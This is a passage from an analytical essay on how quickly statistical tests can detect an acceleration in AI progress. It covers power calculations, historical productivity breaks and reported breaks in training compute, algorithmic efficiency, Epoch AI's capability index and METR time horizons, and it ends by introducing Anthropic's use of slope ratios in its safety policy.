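1/D = 1/D₀ − 1/L, where D₀ = (2.8·s/d)^(2/3)·(3/m)^(1/3).

D₀ is the delay with unlimited history. With a shorter history, the analyst has to wait for more data because the old growth rate is uncertain.

Suppose growth on the ECI rises from 8 to 15 points a year, and six frontier models appear each year. The delays are:

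| History before the change | Noise of 1.5 points | Noise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 months | 8.6 years |
| 2 years | 9 months | 19 months |
| 4 years | 8 months | 14 months |
| Unlimited | 7 months | 11 months |

If L is no longer than D₀, the test never reaches 80% power, however long the analyst waits. Later data eventually determine the new growth rate almost exactly, but they add no information about the old one. With noise of 3 points, D₀ is about 11 months. A new benchmark that starts shortly before a suspected acceleration therefore provides little evidence about it, which was the problem with WeirdML V2.

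D₀ is inversely proportional to the cube root of m, so halving it takes eight times as many models. Reducing the noise to about a third also halves D₀, and running each model on more benchmarks may be easier than persuading companies to release more models.

The formula can also show which changes a test could have found by now. With six models a year and two years of history, these are the smallest slope changes that a 5% test detects with 80% power:

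| Time since the change | Noise of 1.5 points | Noise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 points a year | 23 points a year |
| 12 months | 5.5 points a year | 11 points a year |
| 24 months | 3.0 points a year | 5.9 points a year |

Six months after a change, growth would have to have risen from 8 to about 20 points a year for a test to detect it, even in the less noisy series. A non-significant result at that stage is weak evidence about whether growth has doubled.

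### What lengthens the delay

The nine and 19 months assume favourable conditions. This table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the two years of history and the 80% power:

| Assumption | Noise of 1.5 points | Noise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Known date, independent errors | 9 months | 19 months |
| The model also allows a level jump | 11 months | 20 months |
| The analyst searches for the date | 12 months | 26 months |
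| Neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 16 months | 44 months |

Including a term for a level jump makes a higher slope hardest to confirm when the break is recent, because a few high scores after the break could come from either a jump or a higher slope. The term makes almost no difference once the periods before and after the break are about equally long. The row for an unknown date uses a cut-off of 2.7, from Doornik's formula for a series of 100 points. A series of 20 would probably need a higher cut-off. The last row uses the long-series correction for serial correlation, which somewhat overstates the delay in short series.

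These waits give an 80% chance of detecting the change, so detection can come sooner. With a known date and independent errors, the test has a 50% chance of detecting the change after seven months in the less noisy series and 13 months in the noisier one. The time evaluators take to test a new model and publish its score adds to these waits.

After nine months of faster growth, the series is about 5.5 points above its old path, and after 19 months it is about 11 points above. Those gaps equal about eight and 17 months of growth at the old rate. Anyone who waits for a significant result before preparing for faster progress can expect to start that far behind.

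### When the shocks are permanent

In a random walk, the estimated growth rate over any period is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the number of readings in between does not matter. If the shocks in one year have a standard deviation of w, the standard error of the slope change is

w·√(1/L + 1/D).

The delay with unlimited history is therefore

D₀ = (2.8·w/d)²,

and a shorter history lengthens it by the same rule as before, 1/D = 1/D₀ − 1/L. The squared ratio of noise to change also governs Lorden's bound on the delay in monitoring.

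With yearly shocks of 3 points and a slope change of 7, confirming the change takes 17 months with unlimited history, 27 months with four years of history and more than five years with two years of history. With shocks of 4 points, two years of history are not enough to confirm the change at all. But small permanent shocks need not delay confirmation longer than independent errors do. With shocks of 1.5 points a year and two years of history, the delay is only about five months.

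Permanent shocks lengthen the delay most when the acceleration is small. Halving the slope change makes the delay D₀ four times as long if the noise is a random walk, but only 1.6 times as long if the errors are independent. The delay therefore depends more on which kind of noise the analyst assumes than on almost any other assumption, and a short series doesn't contain enough data to tell which kind is right.

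### The two-to-three-month result

In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the delay was much shorter. Their alarm took two to three months to detect a doubling of the growth rate with moderate noise, if all models accelerated.

The appendix gives an example of how the artificial data was built. In it, 600 models appear at random dates from 2020 to 2030. Capability starts at 0 and rises by 0.35 units a year, with bell-curve noise of 0.05, until the growth rate changes at the start of 2027. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a steady rate throughout. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the program keeps only scores between 5% and 95%.

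The detection program first estimates the true capabilities from the benchmark scores, as the real index does. It also estimates the break date, by finding the one that best fits the record-setting models.

For this example, with seven years of history and all 60 models a year in the fit, the formula for independent errors gives a delay of 2.5 months. It also predicts some of the other results:

| Change in the simulation | Effect on the delay in the simulations | Effect according to the formula |
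|---|---|---|
| Noise eight times as large | 4.1 times as long | 4.2 times as long |
| All models accelerate, instead of a quarter of them | 27% faster detection | 38% shorter |
| Growth quadruples instead of doubling | slightly shorter | about half as long |

The last row is the exception, and it surprised Ho and colleagues. One possible reason is that their program needs several models after the break to estimate a second slope, which would set a minimum delay even for a huge acceleration.

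Sixty models a year is a plausible total, since the fit to real data covered 179 models, but the simulated models lie much closer to one trend than real models do. With noise of 0.05, about two-thirds of them fall within 0.05 units of the trend, whereas GPT-4.5, for example, was 0.19 units below o1. As a result, far more of the simulated models provide information about the frontier. Roughly one in five sets a record, or about 11 a year before the acceleration, compared with about four a year in the ECI series that Epoch AI analysed.

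With six models a year instead of 60, and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a delay of 5.5 months. Cutting the history from seven years to two raises the delay to almost seven months. Noise explains most of the remaining difference from the ECI example, which has delays of nine and 19 months. The simulated noise equals less than two months of progress at the old rate, whereas 1.5 points on the ECI equal more than two months and 3 points equal more than four. The parameter sweep in the appendix covers only rates of 40 or more models a year, so it does not apply to a series of a few frontier models.

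The simulated errors are also independent and follow a bell curve. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether the errors in their real data follow a bell curve. Three rejected the bell curve and one did not. None of the tests checks for serial correlation, which would lengthen the delay more.

Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment will have to decide between the main text and the appendix in several places:

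- The main text compares accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times. The appendix lists 2.5 and 5.
- In the scenario where only some models accelerate, the share is 25% in the main text and 10% in the appendix.
- The appendix says that it bases the trend on the observed growth of about 0.55 units a year, but its example values give 0.35. At 0.55, the formula's delay would fall from 2.5 months to 1.8.
- The appendix's equation for capability includes noise before the acceleration but not after it, although the accompanying text says that the data include noise.
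- A footnote promises a detailed analysis of false positives in the appendix, which has none.

The missing analysis matters most, because the short delay comes with a high rate of false alarms.

### Why a ratio threshold gives so many false alarms

Epoch AI's summary of the paper says the method can "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months" but does not mention the average false-positive rate of 38%.

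A threshold on the slope ratio does not account for the ratio's uncertainty. Ho and colleagues used a threshold of 2 on the historical data. In simulated series where growth never changes, the estimated ratio exceeds 2 by chance in about 23% of cases when the analyst tests for a bend one month before the end. The rate falls to 2% for a bend two months before the end and close to zero for three months. Because the program chooses the break date, it can pick a very recent one, where the second slope depends on a handful of models. A significance test avoids this problem by requiring a larger slope change when there are fewer data.

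The threshold also works badly when the acceleration is real. If growth has exactly doubled, the estimated ratio falls below 2 about half the time, however much data the analyst collects, because more data only narrow the spread of estimates around 2. An analyst who wants to detect a doubling therefore needs a threshold well below 2 and a rule for how precise the estimate must be before it counts.

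Tolerating more false alarms shortens the wait. In the ECI example with two years of history, a one-sided test with a 38% false-positive rate would reach 80% power after 4 months instead of 9 in the less noisy series, and after 8 instead of 19 in the noisier one. That false-positive rate may be acceptable for an alarm that only triggers a closer look, but it is too high to support a claim that progress has accelerated.

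Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest that methods from the sequential-testing literature might do better. A simpler fix would be to keep their simulation but divide the estimated slope change by its standard error. The analyst could then raise the cut-off until only 5% of the series without an acceleration are flagged, and measure the delay again. Epoch AI also notes that real accelerations may be gradual. These would take longer to confirm than a sudden change to the same final growth rate, because the series leaves its old path more slowly.

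### How economists recognised two changes in US productivity

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, and by about 3% again in the following decade, according to Kahn and Rich in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*. Economists took about five years to generally accept each of these two changes.

For the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. In 1970 the council expected long-run growth of 2.8% a year. It lowered the figure to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, so most of the revision came at least three years after the slowdown began. Academic economists began to agree on the slowdown only in the late 1970s.

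For the second change, Edge and colleagues compared forecasts by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the council and a survey of professional forecasters. They also calculated what a simple updating rule would have predicted. All figures are estimates of long-run growth in per cent a year, made at the start of the year shown:

| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
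| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Updating rule, data available at the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Updating rule, revised data | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In 1997, two years into the period of faster growth, all three forecasts were at or below their 1995 level. The large upward revision came in 2000.

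Formal tests were no quicker. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, searched for breaks in labour productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, reports that Hansen's monthly data ran to April 2001 and showed significant breaks, around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. The delay was therefore four to seven years. Hansen found no break in the early 1970s, but his data cover only one sector, so this is weak evidence against an economy-wide slowdown.

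Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in output per hour, using data that ran to 2003. Growth had slowed 30 years before the data ended and recovered eight years before, so a test for one break is a poor choice here. The p-value was about 10% with farms excluded and about 1% with them included.

### Noise, bad data and a slow rule

The random-walk formula suggests that the five-year delay was not unreasonable. Edge and colleagues note that the yearly fluctuations in productivity growth were about as large as the two changes, so w/d is about 1. With 25 years of history and a known break date, a test has an even chance of detecting a change this large after four and a half years, and reaches 80% power only after 11 years. An acceleration in AI may be much larger relative to the noise. With permanent shocks of 3 points a year and a slope change of 7 points, w/d is 0.43, and D₀ falls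 from almost eight years to less than a year and a half.

Economists in the late 1990s also had misleading data. In early 1997, official figures put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.7%. By early 2000, that figure had risen to 2.7%, partly because statisticians had changed how they measured output. No test could have found the acceleration in the 1997 data, because those data showed growth slowing. Refitting a capability index can change its past values in the same way.

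But correct data would not have brought quick recognition either. The updating rule moves the estimated long-run rate by a fixed share of each year's surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115·(this year's growth − old estimate).

After a lasting change, the estimate closes 11.5% of the remaining gap each year, so on average it takes 5.7 years to close half of it. Even with fully revised data, the rule raised its estimate only from 1.7% in 1995 to 2.0% in 2001. Closing 21.9% of the gap each year would cut the 5.7 years to 2.8, but that faster rule also reacts more to changes that don't last. Its estimate fell to 0.8% in 1997, on the data available then, and reached 3.2% in 2004, well above the professional forecasts.

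Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, reach a similar conclusion from a longer record. Data revisions and publication delays make the current trend harder to see, but most changes in the estimated trend come from later years of growth. In one of their examples, the CBO first estimated underlying growth in total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour, at 1.3% for 1999. Revisions published as late as 2021 raised it to about 2.6%.

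### A faster detector and its reversals

Adding other series can shorten the delay. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found that productivity data alone do not provide enough evidence of a change between slow and fast growth. They added consumption and wages and applied a Markov-switching model to the common trend. These series should share productivity's long-run trend but have partly different short-run noise.

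In their later work, Kahn and Rich tested this approach on each August's edition of the data from 1993 on. With hindsight, the model dated the return to fast growth to 1997. The probability of fast growth was clearly higher by the 1998 edition, and by the 1999 edition it was almost the same as in the full data. The delay was about two years, compared with at least three for most forecasters.

The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Kahn and Rich designed it after the acceleration, when they knew that growth had returned to roughly its earlier rate, and van Norden points out that the model assumes such a return. An AI series could easily speed up to a rate never seen before, which two regimes fitted to the past would describe badly. Van Norden also notes that the model's probabilities ignore the uncertainty in its estimated growth rates, so they look more certain than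 they should.

Later editions of the model show that a seemingly clear result can change substantially. In September 2006, the estimated probability that productivity had been in the slow regime in the first quarter of 2006 was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for that same quarter was well over 95%, and 15 months later it had fallen below 60%.

Van Norden's own test results for Canada were similarly unstable. He applied Andrews' end-of-sample test to each quarterly edition of the data on output per worker from 1990 to 2009. Strong evidence of a change in early 1999 persisted from edition to edition until May 2002, when a revision of the output figures eliminated it. Most of the other apparent breaks turned up in data published during recessions, and many disappeared within a year.

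In his simulations, noise alone made many real changes slow to detect. The test detected a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth, about half of Canada's average rate, within five years only about half the time. It detected a change of 1.4 points within two years slightly more than half the time.

A first significant result is therefore weak confirmation. An analyst who reports one for an AI series should fix the break date at that point, repeat the test on each later edition of the data, and publish the results even if the break disappears. The date is then fixed before later models are released, so a test that estimates the new growth rate from only those models' scores needs no correction for the original search for a break date.

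## Breaks reported in AI compute, efficiency and capability

Analysts have reported breaks in training compute and capability. The break in training compute is the oldest and best supported. The acceleration in capability since 2024 is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. The published range for a single year's gain in algorithmic efficiency is wide enough to include a doubling of the growth rate.

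### Training compute

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In a later addendum, OpenAI added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, which gives a slope ratio of 7. OpenAI split the history at 2012 , the year of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom.

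Sevilla and co-authors collected 123 notable systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). In their data, compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards, so its growth rate rose by a factor of about 3.3. They date a third era from late 2015, when companies started to train a separate class of models with 10 to 100 times as much compute. Compute for this class grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

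The first of these breaks is so large that it hardly needs a careful test. Suppose two systems a year scatter around the trend by a factor of six, with 30 years of data before the break and 12 after. A change in doubling time from 20 months to six would then have a t-statistic of about 11, or about 6 if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5. Searching for the break date would not change the conclusion either.

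The size of the change is less certain, because OpenAI estimated the faster rate from less than six years of data. Epoch AI's compute estimates rise 1,600-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or about 4.2-fold a year. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have risen about 270,000-fold over the same period.

In 2024, Epoch AI described frontier training compute since 2010 with a single trend of four- to fivefold growth a year, with no separate break for the third era. The apparent new era was closer to a jump in the level of compute for one group of models, and the rest of the field later caught up.

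The choice of models can also make growth appear to slow. In the earlier example with GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 and Grok 4, growth fell from sixteenfold a year to fourfold. Replacing GPT-2 XL with GPT-3 gives 4.5-fold growth up to GPT-4 and 3.9-fold after it, so the slowdown almost disappears. GPT-2 XL was a small training run for its time, which made the growth that followed look unusually fast.

The main problem for recent years is missing data. The developers of the leading closed models have not published training compute for their 2026 releases. Epoch AI's table of models with a METR time horizon lists 16 closed models released between September 2024 and November 2025, and only three have a compute figure: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenfold range equal to a year and a half of growth in training compute.

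For some of the gaps (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-4), Epoch AI's notes give compute values inferred from benchmark scores. These values are unsuitable for a compute series because any break in capability could then appear as a break in compute.

The most capable model may have used less compute than a weaker one. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI and Grok 4 scored 147.4, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute. A series that tracks the compute of the most capable model would therefore fall between July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, and August 2025, when GPT-5 was.

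With so little data, a test could miss a very large change. Suppose estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.8 and cover the four years before a change at a known date and the 18 months after it. With six estimates a year, growth would have to rise from 4.5-fold to 12-fold a year for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With two estimates a year, it would have to rise to 25-fold. The lack of a reported break in compute since 2024 is so far only weak evidence that growth has been steady.

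### Efficiency rates that could hide a doubling

Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic efficiency from the relation

C = k·log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, which gives the central estimate of sixfold. The results differ widely between families:

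| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Doubling a growth rate squares the yearly factor, so sixfold growth would become 36-fold, which is still within the overall range of 1 to 50. Switching from the first LLaMA family to LLaMA 3.1 raises the estimated yearly factor from 5 to 20. This multiplies the estimated growth rate by 1.9 (log 20 / log 5), although nothing about AI progress has changed. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

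An analyst could keep k fixed and compare two periods, so that some of this uncertainty cancels. But efficiency is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute, and a change in capability growth has a magnified effect on the remainder. In natural logarithms,

efficiency growth = capability growth/k − compute growth.

Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 after it. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the formula gives:

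| k | Yearly efficiency gain before | Yearly efficiency gain after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 4.2× | 69× | 3.0 |
| 0.168 | 1.8× | 13× | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | 1.3× | 7.0× | 7.6 |

The capability slopes differ by a factor of 1.95, but the implied efficiency slopes differ by a factor of three to almost eight. These ratios also depend on the assumption about compute, which is hard to check because figures are missing. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute also doubled, from 4.5-fold to 20-fold a year, the middle row's ratio would fall from 4.4 to 1.9. The efficiency break would disappear entirely only if compute grew about 33-fold a year after April 2024, far more than the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 suggest.

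If the 2024 break in capability is real, there is therefore good reason to think that something other than training compute also sped up. This could be progress in training algorithms or anything else that raises benchmark scores without adding training compute, such as the extra computation that reasoning models do when they answer.

Direct measurements avoid the subtraction by fixing a level of performance and recording how little compute is needed to reach it. OpenAI did this for AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark and found that the compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The six records lie close to a straight line on a log scale, but six points give a break test little power. For a bend fixed at the end of 2015, the estimated change in slope would have to exceed the average growth rate to be statistically significant.

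OpenAI also found faster gains over shorter periods on other tasks. The Transformer surpassed an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute after three years, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with eight times less after one year. Combining these results into one series would make differences between tasks look like an acceleration.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun offers much better data. Participants race to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error on eight H100 chips. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year.

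Each record has a date, a measured time and the code that produced it. Because the target and hardware are fixed, nobody needs to infer capability from benchmarks or estimate training compute. The logarithm of training time is a natural scale for a break test.

METR has not published such a test, but the record list shows a large change in slope. The 20th record, in January 2025, cut the time to about 3 minutes. The speedup was 15-fold over the first eight months and only a further 2.1-fold over the next 14. The annualized speedup fell from about 70-fold to 1.9-fold.

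That slowdown does not show that AI research slowed. METR classified every record by the origin of its main idea and found that the first 20 mostly imported or adapted existing techniques. This was a period of catching up with published research. One of the first 20 records introduced new ideas, compared with a third of the later ones. A break test on data starting in May 2024 would therefore mainly date the end of the catch-up period.

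A test for a new acceleration should start in January 2025. Every improvement stays in the code, so the shocks are permanent, and a larger number of records does not by itself make a change in the growth rate easier to detect. But the improvements since that date are small, averaging about 1.3%, so the total varies less by chance over a year than it would with a few large jumps. If records arrive at random and improvement sizes follow an exponential distribution, a test would need about five months of data to detect a doubling of the recent rate with 80% power. Clusters of related records would lengthen the delay.

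The suspected break date could come from outside the series. METR lists four records, the first from late 2025, that credit an AI agent alongside a person. It rates all four contributions as fairly shallow but considers four too few to distinguish agents from people. The entries also omit how much compute the agents used and how many attempts failed.

Even a clear break would apply only to this task. A technique that speeds up training for a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times as large. Training time also falls when programmers use the chips more efficiently, even if the number of operations stays the same. METR cites two outside analyses of GPT-2 training in which the estimated gain from reducing operations alone was 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. A change in the number or effort of contributors could also change the trend, so a tester should count active participants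 as well as records.

### The April 2024 break in the ECI

The best-known break in capability comes from an Epoch AI analysis of 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch kept the 17 models that set records and tested 5,000 dates for a change in slope, excluding the first and last tenth of the dates.

The table shows the best fit. Its ranges come from a bootstrap in which Epoch AI repeatedly drew new datasets from its models, with replacement, and refitted the line:

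| Quantity | Estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI reported a BIC of 47.0 for the bent line and 50.4 for the straight one, which it converted into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend. That would raise a prior probability of 20% for a break to about 59%. The bent line also had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets. This figure is not the probability of a break. It also does not measure how often the method would find a break where none exists, because the resampled datasets contain whatever bend the real data have.

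Epoch AI published the scores and corrected its method after someone pointed out a weakness in how it joined the two lines. The correction moved the break date by one day. But the analysis didn't adjust a significance test for the date search, allow for serial correlation or include a term for a jump in level. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves, in April 2026, included smooth acceleration and a separate line for reasoning models.

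Epoch AI's published scores allow some of the missing checks. At the best break date, the estimated slope change of 7.1 has a t-statistic of 3.2. Doornik's cut-off for a date chosen by searching is 2.7, which rises to about 3.2 with this few data points. The result is therefore at the 5% threshold even if the errors are independent. The estimated correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.23, and short series tend to understate this correlation. Correcting for the estimated 0.23, without adjusting for any understatement, reduces the t-statistic to about 2.5, below the cut-off.

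The evidence is stronger if the tester takes the date from outside the series, such as 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The table shows four fits to the record-setting models:

| Fit | Growth before | Growth after | Slope ratio | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bend at the best date, April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Separate lines before and after September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
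| The same, starting with GPT-4 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Permanent shocks, starting with GPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The fit in the second row also allows the level to jump, and there is a gap of 4.7 points between its lines in September 2024. Part of the apparent slope change in the first row comes from that gap.

The t-statistic of 2.9 depends on estimating the noise separately for each period. The typical residual is 4.2 points before September 2024 and 1.3 points after. Pooling the two periods would reduce the t-statistic to 1.6. Separate estimates are more convincing here because the early scores are less precise. The 90% interval for Gopher, the oldest model in the series, is 27 points wide.

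The much larger apparent acceleration in the third row depends heavily on one model, GPT-4. It scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.8 points higher. In a series that starts with GPT-4, the earlier period includes this plateau, which lowers its growth rate. If GPT-4's true score was 5 points lower, which is well within its 90% interval, the earlier growth rate rises from 3.1 to 7.5 and the slope ratio falls to 1.8.

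If each deviation is a permanent shock, as the fourth row assumes, there is no significant change. That assumption is extreme for scores with this much measurement error, but 17 data points are too few to rule out that a substantial share of the shocks are permanent.

Later data strengthen the case for an acceleration. Epoch AI's trend analysis, with data up to September 2026, found that the frontier had kept rising linearly at 14 points a year since September 2024. The original search for a break date didn't use the models released in 2026, so it can't explain why fast growth continued that year. The continued growth also makes a brief run of lucky scores an unlikely explanation. The new data don't settle whether growth sped up by 60% or more than doubled, because that depends on the earlier, noisier years.

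Ho and colleagues' estimate of 1.95, just below their own threshold of 2, adds little separate support because it also comes from Epoch AI's benchmark collection. They found a bend in the same month, and the difference between 1.95 and 1.85 mostly reflects different choices in handling the same data. Their method also has the high false-alarm rate described earlier.

### Three doubling times from METR

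METR has published three doubling times for its 50% time horizon, each from a line fitted to record-setting models released after a different date. METR gave them for both its old and its new task suite:

| Models included | Old suite, days | New suite, days | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 | not given |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 107 to 161 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | not given |

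The change of tasks accounts for part of the apparent 2.2-fold acceleration in progress (197 divided by 89), since the equivalent ratio on the old suite is 1.8.

The intervals don't test for a break. METR calculated them by resampling tasks and repeated runs, so they show how the estimate might vary with other tasks, but not how much the slope might vary if companies had released different models or the same models at different times.

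Fitting a line only to data since January 2024 amounts to choosing that month as the break date, because the second line in a Chow test also ignores the data before the break. An analyst who tries start dates in 2019, 2023 and 2024 and then quotes the fastest rate has searched over break dates without adjusting for the search. If growth accelerates smoothly, each later start date will give a faster rate even though there is no break.

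This comparison also uses the models since 2024 twice, because the line since 2019 includes them and they pull it towards the faster rate. A break test should compare the models after the proposed break date with those before it.

The choice is especially important here because METR's series has the same plateau as the ECI. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version has 3.6. The plateau can go into the earlier period or the later one. A rough calculation uses only the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5:

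| Dividing date | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, start of the plateau | 190 days | 151 days | 1.3 |
| November 2023, end of the plateau | 225 days | 116 days | 1.9 |

Moving the break date by eight months changes a modest acceleration into a near doubling, although the models are almost the same. Starting the later period in 2024 puts the whole plateau in the earlier period, which makes the contrast between the two close to the largest possible.

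Epoch AI also fitted a bent line to METR's data and found that the growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024. This is much less than the doubling times of 197 and 89 days imply. Epoch's estimate uses the old task suite, which gave slower recent growth than the new one.

Known measurement problems are too small to explain the full difference between doubling times of 197 and 89 days. The March 2026 correction described by METR lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If that reduction grew steadily over the period, it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to only about 93.

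*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times on which all the horizons depend. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or from a guess. Allowing for that uncertainty, and for failed human attempts, changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But including failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

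Doubling times are more robust because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR and warns that it could change the doubling time.

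The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a similar trend for cyber tasks. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It shortened the estimated doubling time in 2026, after new models performed above the trend.

A revised doubling time doesn't by itself show that the growth rate changed, because a one-time jump in level also steepens a refitted line. Suppose horizons double every eight months for two years and also jump by a factor of two at month 18. A single line fitted to all the data gives a doubling time of just under six months, although the growth rate was the same before and after the jump. To tell a jump from faster growth, the institute would need to fit separate lines before and after the suspected break and check whether the gap above the old trend keeps widening.

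### How much the agreement is worth

The ECI and METR's horizons both show faster growth from some time in 2024. They use different tasks and formulas, so some errors can't explain both results, such as a mistake in METR's task timing or an overrated new mathematics benchmark in the ECI.

Both series follow nearly the same models, so their agreement on when growth sped up should not count as two independent findings. If a company delays a release by four months, both series stay flat for longer and then rise together. The plateau after GPT-4 appears in both for this reason, and it lowers the earlier growth rate in both.

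A second series adds less evidence the more closely its deviations from trend match those of the first. If two equally informative series each give a t-statistic of 2 and their deviations are unrelated, the combined t-statistic is 2.8. If the deviations have a correlation of 0.8, it is only 2.1. Ho and colleagues report a close match between capability scores and log horizons, but two series that both rise over time will match closely even if their deviations are unrelated, so that match does not measure the correlation between deviations. A tester could estimate this correlation from the models that appear in both series, by comparing each model's deviation from trend in one series with its deviation in the other.

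The two series may also share the distortions described earlier, from sharper benchmarks and from tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI's best estimates of the break dates are six months apart. Such estimates are imprecise enough that the gap could reflect a single change, but it could also reflect two separate ones.

Taken together, the series make it likely that benchmark performance has accelerated since 2024, with a slope ratio between 1.3 and 3. Their agreement helps rule out measurement errors that affect only one index. It does much less to rule out the effect of an unusual release history, and almost nothing to show that the acceleration extends beyond benchmarks to other work.

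### Newer claims

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that progress on real work is much slower than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He reports that the length of internal research tasks OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than predicted from June to October 2026.

This evidence helps show what the horizons mean in practice, but it doesn't show that progress has slowed. The four months of data include no earlier growth rate to compare with, and real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the two rates could have differed all along. It also doesn't refute the 2024 break, which concerns benchmark performance. If the two rates stay this far apart for another year or two, the acceleration in the ECI and METR's horizons will look much less like a general acceleration in useful ability.

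The other new claim is that growth sped up again. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal test scores, in which the trend line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Infobae gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio of the new slope to the old. The scores include three internal models that are better than any public model.

Epoch AI's public frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no comparable bend. With six record-setting models a year and noise of 1.3 points, a test on data up to September 2026 would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in October 2025 from 14 to about 22 points a year. A near doubling across the whole public frontier would therefore probably be visible by now, but an acceleration at one company, partly in models it has not released, might not be.

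## A slope ratio as evidence in Anthropic's safety assessments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a slope ratio as evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research causes a dramatic and sustained acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next one faster.

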